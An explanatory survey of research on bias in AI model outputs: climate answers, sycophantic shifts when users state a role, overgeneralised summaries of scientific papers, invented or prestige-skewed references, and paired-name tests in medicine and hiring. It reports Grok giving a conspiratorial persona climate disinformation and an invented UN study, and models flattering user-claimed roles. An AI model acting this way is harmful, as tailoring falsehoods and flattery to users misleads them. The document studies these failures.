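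How urgent a threat is depends partly on values, so Grok's refusal to give a plain yes is not in itself an error. Many scientists would accept its third answer, that the planet will endure while human systems and vulnerable species face the greatest risks. The "both sides" answer is worse. It treats the belief that everyone will die and the belief that climate change is a hoax as equally extreme, which wrongly suggests that the truth lies halfway between them. The scientific consensus rejects the hoax claim entirely and expects serious damage.

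A few answers can't establish how often this happens. Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French non-profit Data for Good, told the reporter that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did so. The claims included old arguments that solar cycles or natural variability explain the warming. The article doesn't describe the test behind the 10% figure, so the figure is hard to assess.

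The cause is also uncertain. Dessler noticed that earlier versions of Grok had answered differently, which suggests that xAI changed something. The article also mentions that Grok draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common. Grok's explanation for the shift was the company's effort to make it politically neutral, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

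Later that year the campaign group Global Witness tested Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI with two invented users. According to The Nerve, "April Peters" trusted scientists and mainstream news, while "Harry Smith" disliked scientists and didn't believe Covid-19 was real. All three chatbots gave Peters reasonably reliable information. Meta AI gave Smith much the same, but ChatGPT's answers changed a lot and Grok's changed most. Grok recommended influencers to Smith as "climate truth-tellers" and invented a UN study about net zero. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025) adds that Grok called attendees of the COP30 climate talks "globalist parasites".

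These results go well beyond false balance and look very different from Cheon's. Cheon's sceptics doubted particular claims about climate science, whereas Smith held a whole set of conspiratorial beliefs. Global Witness also tested finished products, whose instructions and searches can change an answer. Its test with two invented users shows that popular chatbots can give such answers, but not how many real users get them.

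### Cautious solutions

A 2025 paper by van der Ven and colleagues in *Environmental Research Letters* is the main study of the solutions chatbots propose, but the team tested chatbots from 2023: ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) describes the design. The team wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions of environmental problems. Three researchers separately put the prompts to each chatbot for nine problems, including climate change, deforestation, soil erosion and plastic in the sea, which produced 1,512 answers. The researchers coded the answers for types of bias known from earlier studies and counted how often certain words appeared.

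The chatbots mostly proposed modest changes, such as cleaner technology and more public education. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven writes that they avoided proposals to dismantle colonialism or rethink endless economic growth, and that the term "environmental justice" was missing from nearly every answer. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

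Van der Ven calls this caution a bias because small steps won't avert environmental crises in time. But the size of a problem doesn't determine which solution would work. Economists disagree about whether rich countries could stop growing without doing more harm than good, and a policy can cut emissions only if legislatures pass it. A chatbot's preference for carbon taxes and heat pumps over an end to growth may be defensible, or at least repeat a judgement that most governments have made.

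That defence doesn't cover the chatbots' advice to promote public awareness and education. Van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended these measures, despite what the researcher calls overwhelming evidence that awareness doesn't work. If the evidence is that strong, people who disagree about capitalism can still agree that the advice is factually wrong.

Leaving radical options out is also harder to defend than ranking them low. Users can't weigh an idea that the answer never mentions, so by the standard of balance between viewpoints the omission is a bias, whatever the merits of the idea. But there is no agreed list of the options an answer should include. A researcher who favoured nuclear power or geoengineering could draw up a different list and find a different bias.

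The findings on blame raise a similar problem. The researchers asked the chatbots who causes each problem and who is most responsible, and asked for names. The answers pointed mainly to governments, gave businesses some of the responsibility and largely overlooked investors. A government licenses an oil field, a bank finances it, a company drills it and motorists burn the petrol. Measurements can show how much carbon dioxide results, but not how to divide the blame. The near-absence of investors is therefore a stronger finding than the ranking of governments above businesses. Global Witness reports in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) that some mainstream chatbots it tested a year earlier did not adequately reflect the part fossil fuel companies have played in the climate crisis.

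### Whose knowledge the answers use

The chatbots in van der Ven's study relied mainly on quantitative research, disproportionately by male scientists in industrialised countries, and played down local and Indigenous knowledge. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that chatbots' answers can be accurate on the core facts about climate change and still favour the perspective of science and engineering.

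Urzedo and colleagues (2024) studied what ChatGPT says about ecological restoration, the repair of damaged ecosystems. They asked it 30 questions, 1,000 times each, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Two-thirds of the evidence in the answers came from the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia. The answers never mentioned almost a quarter of the 81 countries with official restoration commitments. Indigenous and community groups made up only 2% of the organisations mentioned. Trees made up almost 92% of the mentions of plant types, although planting trees on grassland or savanna can damage these ecosystems.

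The researchers compared how often the chatbot mentioned each country with how much land that country had promised to restore. This is a sensible standard for questions about where restoration is happening, but less so for questions about leading experts, who may work far from the land they study. Rich countries also publish much of the research, so a chatbot could represent the literature fairly and still fail this test.

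The researchers checked 150 experts named in the answers and found that 57 had an incorrect name or affiliation or no connection with restoration. In a follow-up, GPT-4 named real experts more reliably than GPT-3.5, but 57% of them were still in the United States, down from 73%.

### Attitudes compared with the German public

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about attitudes using 31 models from the United States, Germany, France and China. It compared their answers with a representative 2024 survey of 2,552 people in Germany. Each model had to answer in German with only a single number. The researchers excluded eight other models, five because they failed simple factual questions, such as whether Paris is in Spain, and three because they changed their answers when the options appeared in a different order.

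Seventeen survey items produce two scores from 0 to 10. Seven items measure "affect", or emotional concern, such as whether the respondent worries about the environment future generations will inherit. The other ten measure "cognition", or how people think about environmental issues. They include statements that the industrialised world has reached natural limits to growth, and that only a fundamental reorganisation of the economy and way of life can solve environmental problems. The cognition items don't test factual knowledge, such as how much greenhouse gas producing a kilo of beef releases, so someone who knows the science thoroughly could reject both statements.

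Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the German average on both scales, four scored below it on both, and eight had mixed results. However, 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about 68% of the population. Most models therefore gave greener answers than the average German, but not unusually green ones. The two Grok models were among the six lowest scorers. Kunkel's team found no systematic link between the scores and a model's size or country of origin.

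The instructions may account for some of the difference. They described the user, "if relevant", as living in a two-person household in a large German city. The Greens have more support in Germany's big cities than in the countryside, so a model that adapts to the user might have given greener answers. Repeating the test without mentioning the city would show whether this happened.

The researchers suggest that the models' attitudes largely represent the scientific consensus on sustainability. The two scores can't support this claim because most of the items are about values. A high score is evidence that a model agrees with a green outlook, but its factual accuracy needs a separate test.

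The models' answers about carbon prices were less green than their answers about environmental attitudes. Kunkel and colleagues asked the models what a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions costs society and what it should cost to emit one. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. Eleven models gave prices of up to 100 euros, close to the average price of EU emission permits in 2025, which was 73 euros. These models may have repeated a market price that appears often in their training text.

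The official figure itself depends on a judgment about how much weight to give future harm. The agency's estimate discounts later harm by 1% a year, so harm 50 years from now counts for $1/1.01^{50}$, or about 61%, of the same harm today. At 3% a year it would count for only about 23%, and the estimate would be much lower. Most models put the cost to society at least as high as the price they recommended. A model might, for example, accept the damage estimate but recommend a lower price to protect poorer households. The researchers warn against reading much into the answers to the money questions. When asked about the value of ecosystems, some models gave answers that differed by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions.

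All the models recommended behaviour that would reduce emissions, such as eating less meat or switching to an electric car. The potential reductions ranged from under 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year, and depend on how the user lives now. For example, switching to an electric car would not reduce the emissions of someone who cycles everywhere.

### When the user states a role

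Kunkel's team also tested whether a stated occupation would change three of the models. They used six roles, including a chief financial officer (CFO), a scientist, an economically liberal politician and an employee of an environmental charity. In one version the model had to play the role ("You are the CFO"), and in the other the user claimed it ("I am the CFO"). If $a_0$ and $c_0$ are a model's normal affect and cognition scores, and $a_r$ and $c_r$ are its scores with role $r$, the average shift is

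$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{r=1}^{6}\sqrt{(a_r-a_0)^2+(c_r-c_0)^2}.$$

| Model | Model plays the role | User claims the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

A shift of 1.93 is equivalent to moving about 1.4 points on both scales, which is large given that the 31 models' normal scores all fell between about 6 and 10. The formula measures only the size of a shift, but the individual results show that the charity role raised both scores and the liberal politician role usually lowered them.

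Kunkel and colleagues interpret the shifts for users as sycophancy but, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, role-play may explain some of them. Many of the survey's items are in the first person, such as "It worries me when I think about" the future. If a user says "I am the CFO of a large corporation" and then asks the model to rate that sentence, the model could reasonably think it should predict the CFO's answer. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers use similar introductions to measure how accurately models reproduce the views of real groups of Germans, and they count a shift towards the group as a success. Asking for advice on a company's climate policy would separate the two explanations better, because the user would clearly want the model's own assessment.

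### Too cautious and greener than the public

The chatbots in Van der Ven's study seemed too cautious about the environment, while most of the models in Kunkel's study seemed greener than the public. The studies tested different models, so the models may have changed between 2023 and 2026. But both results could also be true of a single model, because the researchers compared the answers with different standards. Suppose environmental policies are rated from 0 (no change) to 10 (a complete restructuring of the economy). If the public averages 5, a model scores 6 and a researcher thinks the crisis calls for 9, the model is one point greener than the public and three points too cautious for the researcher.

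The form of the questions also affects what a study finds. Kunkel's team asked models to rate statements about limits to growth, while Van der Ven's team asked open questions and recorded what the chatbots brought up. A model could agree with a statement that the economy needs fundamental change, yet never raise the idea when a user asks how to stop deforestation. Each method would detect only one of these behaviors.

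## Comparing AI summaries and references with the scientific literature

Researchers can test for bias more strictly in science than in politics, because people who disagree about a subject can still agree on what a paper claimed. They can compare a model's summary with the original paper and count the claims that have become broader. If a model recommends papers, they can look each one up in a bibliographic database to see whether it exists and how many other papers cite it. By contrast, they have no agreed list of the climate policies a chatbot ought to mention.

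### Counting overgeneralisations

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half of them from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two coders checked each text for three features:

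- a generic, meaning a claim about a whole category without a number or a word like "some", such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied
- a recommendation to do something

A text with any of these counted as generalised, and all others as restricted. A model overgeneralised if its summary of a restricted text was generalised. A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

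One of the originals reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omitted the dose, the placebo comparison, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index.

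Among the medical abstracts, 20% of the originals were already generalised. The share of generalised summaries was higher, and it depended on what the researchers asked for:

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

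The paper's best-known result is that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, after subtracting the originals' 20%. These are net figures, so a summary that narrowed a broad claim cancels out one that broadened a narrow claim.

It also applies only to medicine. Of the other 100 original abstracts, 88% were already generalised, which left the models little room to generalise further. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, produced 33 more generalised texts than the originals across all 200 abstracts, and 30 of those were medical. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts.

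Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that it works like telling people not to think of a pink elephant. It may also be that, because a general claim can be accurate, models don't take a request for accuracy as a request to keep a result's limits. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made generalised summaries more likely.

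### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

The 100 clinical articles also had summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Compared with these, the AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of being generalised, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The odds are the number of generalised summaries for each restricted one. These invented counts give a similar ratio:

| | Generalised | Restricted | Odds |
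|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| AI summaries | 55 | 45 | 1.22 |

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{55/45}{20/80} \approx 4.9$$

In this example, 55% of the AI summaries are generalised, 2.75 times the 20% of human ones. An odds ratio of nearly five therefore doesn't mean "five times more likely", although Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* uses that phrase and the paper's own abstract suggests the same. The more common the outcome, the more the odds ratio exceeds the ratio of the two percentages. If half the human summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI share at 83%, only 1.7 times as high.

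The ratio also combines results from very different models. The paper's regression results imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Versions of GPT-4 wrote two-thirds of the AI summaries in this comparison, so a different mix of models would have given a different overall ratio. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, because specialists write it for other specialists. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, and the models might compare better with them.

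### Whether a summary ought to simplify

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake in a summary depends on the summary's purpose. The coding rules lend this objection some support because they classify claims by their form, regardless of whether they are true. For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which counted as an overgeneralisation even though few readers would feel misled by it.

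Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general claims are sometimes justified, and they didn't judge whether the evidence supported each one. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants that paper's claims, so a broader claim is a fault in the summary even if it is correct.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific backgrounds preferred the AI-simplified text for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, although the researchers warn that simplifying can reduce scientific accuracy. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, add that the alternative to reading an AI summary is often reading nothing, and that even an overstated summary may be better.

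They think the answer depends on how the summary is used. A researcher deciding whether to open a paper mainly needs to know which way the result went, whereas someone writing a clinical guideline needs to know which patients it applies to. They worry that a summary made for the first purpose will be saved, shared and eventually used for the second. This is a prediction, since they say nobody has yet tracked a summary through those steps.

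Whether broad wording matters also depends on how people read it. In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how widely the conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

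Generics seemed to apply more widely than past-tense versions of the same finding, by 0.36 points. The groups also read them differently:

| Group | How widely generics apply, compared with laypeople | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

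These differences are modest, apart from the models' credibility ratings, but they weaken the argument that all readers know how to interpret a simplified claim. A medical researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may have exceptions in mind that a lay reader doesn't think of. Participants also found the past tense slightly more credible than the generic.

When asked which wording best reports a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic statement with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time. Peters and colleagues think such preferences may help explain why models overgeneralise. DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation well, because it mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did, but an earlier version had written some of the most overgeneralised summaries in 2025.

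### Evidence from newer models

In the 2025 study, most newer models overgeneralised more than the older ones. Tests on 2026 models have used other tasks and measures, so they can't confirm that trend, but their results lean in the same direction.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and an AI judge decided which version sounded more certain. When the models simply paraphrased a scientific finding, certainty changed in 38 to 64% of cases, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical texts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The paper also cites estimates that about 30% of findings become inflated as human writers pass them on through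 the media.

In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word, because it had reduced overgeneralisation in their tests. Belem's team, however, found that choosing words this way increased the distortion of certainty. The two studies measured different things, but users can't assume that a lower temperature makes summaries more accurate.

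*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested systems that search for many sources and write a report on them. For each main conclusion, one AI agent gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

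The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. But this disagreement can't explain the wide gap between Gemini and the others. Claude models had stayed closest to their sources in 2025, so a good record on single abstracts doesn't guarantee one on long reports.

One likely reason is that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%; for the rest, they relied on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell by over half. This instruction was more specific than the request for accuracy that backfired in 2025.

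Other results look more favourable. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting any information, but GPT-5 made 67 omissions and Gemini made 68. *SciZoom* (2026) found that when models summarised a paper at several lengths, the versions contradicted one another at most 0.4% of the time. Neither result rules out overgeneralisation, because a model can broaden a claim by leaving out a condition.

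The original papers are also an imperfect standard for judging AI summaries. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly thousands of papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, abstracts made stronger claims than discussion sections. A summary that matches such an abstract exactly can still overstate what the researchers wrote in their discussion.

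### Invented references

Some of the papers a model recommends may not exist, an error that a single database search can expose. Even when every paper is real and relevant, the list may favour famous ones. Researchers can detect this bias only by comparing many recommendations with the literature as a whole.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, published in March, Naser (2026) had ten models recommend papers in four fields, then searched three databases for the resulting 69,557 references. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

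These figures overstate how much the models invented. References that narrowly missed the threshold for a match counted as hallucinated, but when a model with web search checked 75 of these near matches, it found that 71 were real. Counting near matches as matches lowers the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Haiku's rate to 22.8%. Many of the remaining failures are garbled versions of real titles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which checked the individual details of references, also found that outright fabrication was uncommon. GPT-5 had the highest fabrication rate of three models, at 2.2% of details, and missing details were a much bigger problem.

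Errors are also a bias when they are more common for some fields or countries than for others. In Naser's audit, 27% of references in AI and language research were unconfirmed, compared with 50% in structural engineering, where fewer papers are free to read online. Naser also cites work by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which over 80% of references were hallucinated for prompts about lower-income countries.

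An AI may also cite a real paper that doesn't support its claim. Spitale and Germani cite tests of 14 models working as research agents. Over 94% of the links worked, but the sources supported the claims only 39 to 77% of the time.

### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect in 1968, named after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In science, it means that much-cited work attracts further citations partly because it is already well known. AI could strengthen the effect because famous papers appear more often in a model's training text, which makes the model more likely to recommend them. If researchers then cite those papers, the papers become even better known.

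To measure the first half of this loop, researchers compare each recommended work's citation count with the distribution in its field. In Naser's audit, the median citation count of confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, roughly 4 to 23 times the median of 50 to 100 for papers in the four fields. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references were also free to read, compared with about 50 to 55% of published research.

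Part of this gap exists because Naser asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. A good librarian given the same request would also choose well-known papers. The field median is also a low baseline because it includes many papers that hardly anyone cites.

The audit also suggests that fewer errors can come with more bias. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the fewest unconfirmed references, and the papers they recommended had the highest median citation counts, above 1,000. Haiku 4.5 had the most unconfirmed references and a median of only 362 citations. A model that mostly recommends famous papers is less likely to get a title wrong, so a company could reduce invented references while increasing the bias toward famous papers. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but an audit that reports only invented references would not detect this bias.

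### Whose work models recommend

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI recommendations for skews by gender, race and country. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI research, then compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and their own judgement. The models didn't recommend significantly more men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries than the lists contained.

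This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The lists were mostly male, so a model that matched them reproduced the field's existing imbalance. Software guessed each scholar's race from their name, and different programs often disagreed. With lists of 50, the test could also miss a moderate skew. The result may not apply to other subjects either, since the restoration experts in Urzedo and colleagues' study were mostly based in the US. Experiments that change only the gender or prestige of a paper's authors can test for unequal treatment more directly.

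Tian and colleagues seem to contradict Naser on citation counts, because the papers their models recommended had fewer citations on average than those on the expert lists. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Naser compared the models' recommendations with an ordinary paper, while Tian's team compared them with a list chosen partly for its high citation counts. A model's recommendations can easily have far more citations than the average paper and fewer than the classics.

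### How models cite compared with researchers

It is better to compare an AI's references with those a researcher cited at the same point in a paper. In *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues took 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences and hid each sentence that contained a citation. They gave six models the sentences before and after it, the paper's title and the number of works cited, and asked each model to write a replacement with its own references. An AI judge labelled each citation as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it.

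| | Researchers | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20–41% |
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 11–17% |
| Citations of the authors' own work or their direct collaborators' | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |

When the researchers had cited a paper to disagree with it or contrast it with their own work, the models turned the citation into a supporting one 13 to 31% of the time. The reverse happened in only 4 to 8% of cases. Live web search made little difference in GPT-5.1, the only model Liu and colleagues tested with it. A researcher who let a model write these sentences would make the field look less disputed than it is.

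Even by this stricter standard, the models again cited more famous work than the researchers did. The papers they cited had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the researchers' choices, and the gap was widest for supporting citations. For contrasting citations, the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the researchers did. This age gap remained when Liu's team excluded papers too new to be in each model's training data.

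Human citation practice isn't a neutral standard for judging AI-generated references. Researchers cite themselves and their collaborators partly because they know that work best and partly out of loyalty or self-interest. A model whose references don't reflect these ties may lead an author to unfamiliar research, but it may also omit a closely related paper from the same laboratory.

Liu and colleagues measured how models would cite, but not whether published papers have changed. Measuring that would require knowing which references a model had suggested, which authors seldom disclose. Spitale and Germani cite a survey of 2,046 papers in medical education journals, of which only 2.5% disclosed any use of AI.

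## Experiments that change one personal detail

Comparing a model's references with published work can't show whether an author's name itself affected the choice. To test that, researchers submit the same case twice with only one detail changed, such as the name, and compare the outputs. Rickman's study of care notes was one such paired-case experiment.

The design comes from field tests of job discrimination with fictitious CVs. In the best-known one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names, and candidates with White-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, got more replies than candidates called Lakisha or Jamal. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to AI hiring, using men's and women's names. Models are easier to test than employers. As Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out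 in *Prestige over merit*, an employer who kept receiving the same CV would detect the experiment, so field researchers need many different CVs. A model reached by API has no memory of earlier requests, so a researcher can submit the same document thousands of times.

### Measuring the difference

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a name common among White Americans and one with a name common among Black Americans. A model decides whom to interview, with these invented results:

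| | Black-named copy selected | Black-named copy rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-named copy selected | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| White-named copy rejected | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The model selects 30% of the White-named copies and 25% of the Black-named ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. The selection ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

$$\frac{250/1000}{300/1000} \approx 0.83.$$

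US guidelines on employee selection include a rule of thumb for this ratio, the four-fifths rule. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) include the rule in *AgentFairBench*, a set of hiring, lending and medical cases for testing models. The model in the example passes with a ratio of 0.83.

The model still treats the two names unequally. The decisions differed in 110 pairs, and 80 of those favoured the White name. If the name made no difference, the split would be close to 55 each, and a split of 80 to 30 would almost never occur by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 7 points. A model can also fail the rule on weak evidence. With selection rates of 3% and 2%, the ratio would be 0.67, but a difference of 30 selections to 20 could easily be due to chance.

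The 110 changed decisions overstate the effect of the name, because a model may also change its decision when the request stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent took a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Random changes mostly cancel out in the net difference, so the net difference of 50 is better evidence of the name's effect than the total of 110.

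Comparing several groups can also make chance variation look like bias. Morla and colleagues calculate that even if names have no effect on a model's scores, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups will average about 2.25 times the usual gap between two runs. They admit that in an earlier draft they mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. Similarly, a study that makes 100 comparisons at the usual threshold will find about five "significant" differences by chance, so careful researchers use a stricter threshold when they make more comparisons.

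### Medicine

Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, presenting each with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

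Some disadvantaged groups therefore got more care than the comparison group. That isn't necessarily an advantage. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a patient with stomach pain who gets a psychiatric referral may feel that nobody believes the pain is real.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a patient's background changed models' answers about digestive complaints. A model wrote 100 cases, and two specialists checked them. Ten models then answered four questions about each case, once with no personal background and 33 times with different backgrounds. Their answers about mental health referral varied more than those about bowel disease, further tests and endoscopy. Compared with a patient whose background was not given, a homeless Black patient had 1.63 times the odds of a mental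 health referral, a Black transgender woman 1.50 times, a low-income patient 1.49 times and an unemployed patient 1.48 times.

Some of these differences could be medically justified. Homelessness and unemployment often go with depression, so a doctor might reasonably ask about it. But the article on AI health literacy notes that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences Omar's team found. A patient's circumstances may properly count in deciding on a referral, but fewer of them bear on urgency. Being homeless, for example, may affect where a patient with a broken leg should go after treatment, but it doesn't make the fracture more or less urgent.

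For this reason, triage, the decision about who needs care first, makes a cleaner test. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten publicly downloadable models, which rated the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one line to each case, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured", and had the models rate it again. Although the instructions said to ignore such details, a small Qwen model changed its rating 16% of the time. After further training on triage cases, it did so 5% of the time. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently more stable.

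These percentages measure how often an extra line changed the model's answer, which is not quite the same as unequal treatment. The baseline is a case that doesn't mention insurance, so a model that raised the urgency equally for insured and uninsured children would have a high rate of change even though it treated both groups alike. Some of the added lines, such as arrival by ambulance or concerns about safety at home, might also affect a good triage nurse's decision.

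Race and sex may now affect models' recommendations less than social circumstances do, at least in the treatment of pain. Human doctors have a poor record of treating pain equally. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, also recommended different treatment depending on the patient's race and gender.

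In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models on 56 pain cases, 50 of them written by a clinician. Each case appeared with every combination of four races and two sexes, either stated or implied by a name. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and any differences in pain ratings averaged less than one point out of ten. The results on opioids are less certain, because the first part of the study, on four small models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected the results far more than the patient's race or sex. The same White men received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

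Omar's team did find differences by race, so the two studies don't fully agree, though they used different models and asked different questions. Young and Matthews also cite a triage study that found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. Young and Matthews's own result may not hold for every model or task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that a version of Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

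Testing race and sex separately can miss a bias against people with a particular combination of the two, such as Black women. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combined effects in emergency triage, and Aljohani and colleagues credit it with revealing them.

### Hiring

Hiring studies differ on which group benefits. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) summarises a large experiment by An and colleagues, published in 2025, in which several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado covering 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly every model favoured women.

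Morla and colleagues found that White men's names scored lowest in every hiring result that remained statistically significant after correction. The effect was small, at most about a third of the normal variation between requests. Three of the four models they tested came from the same company.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models from different years, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

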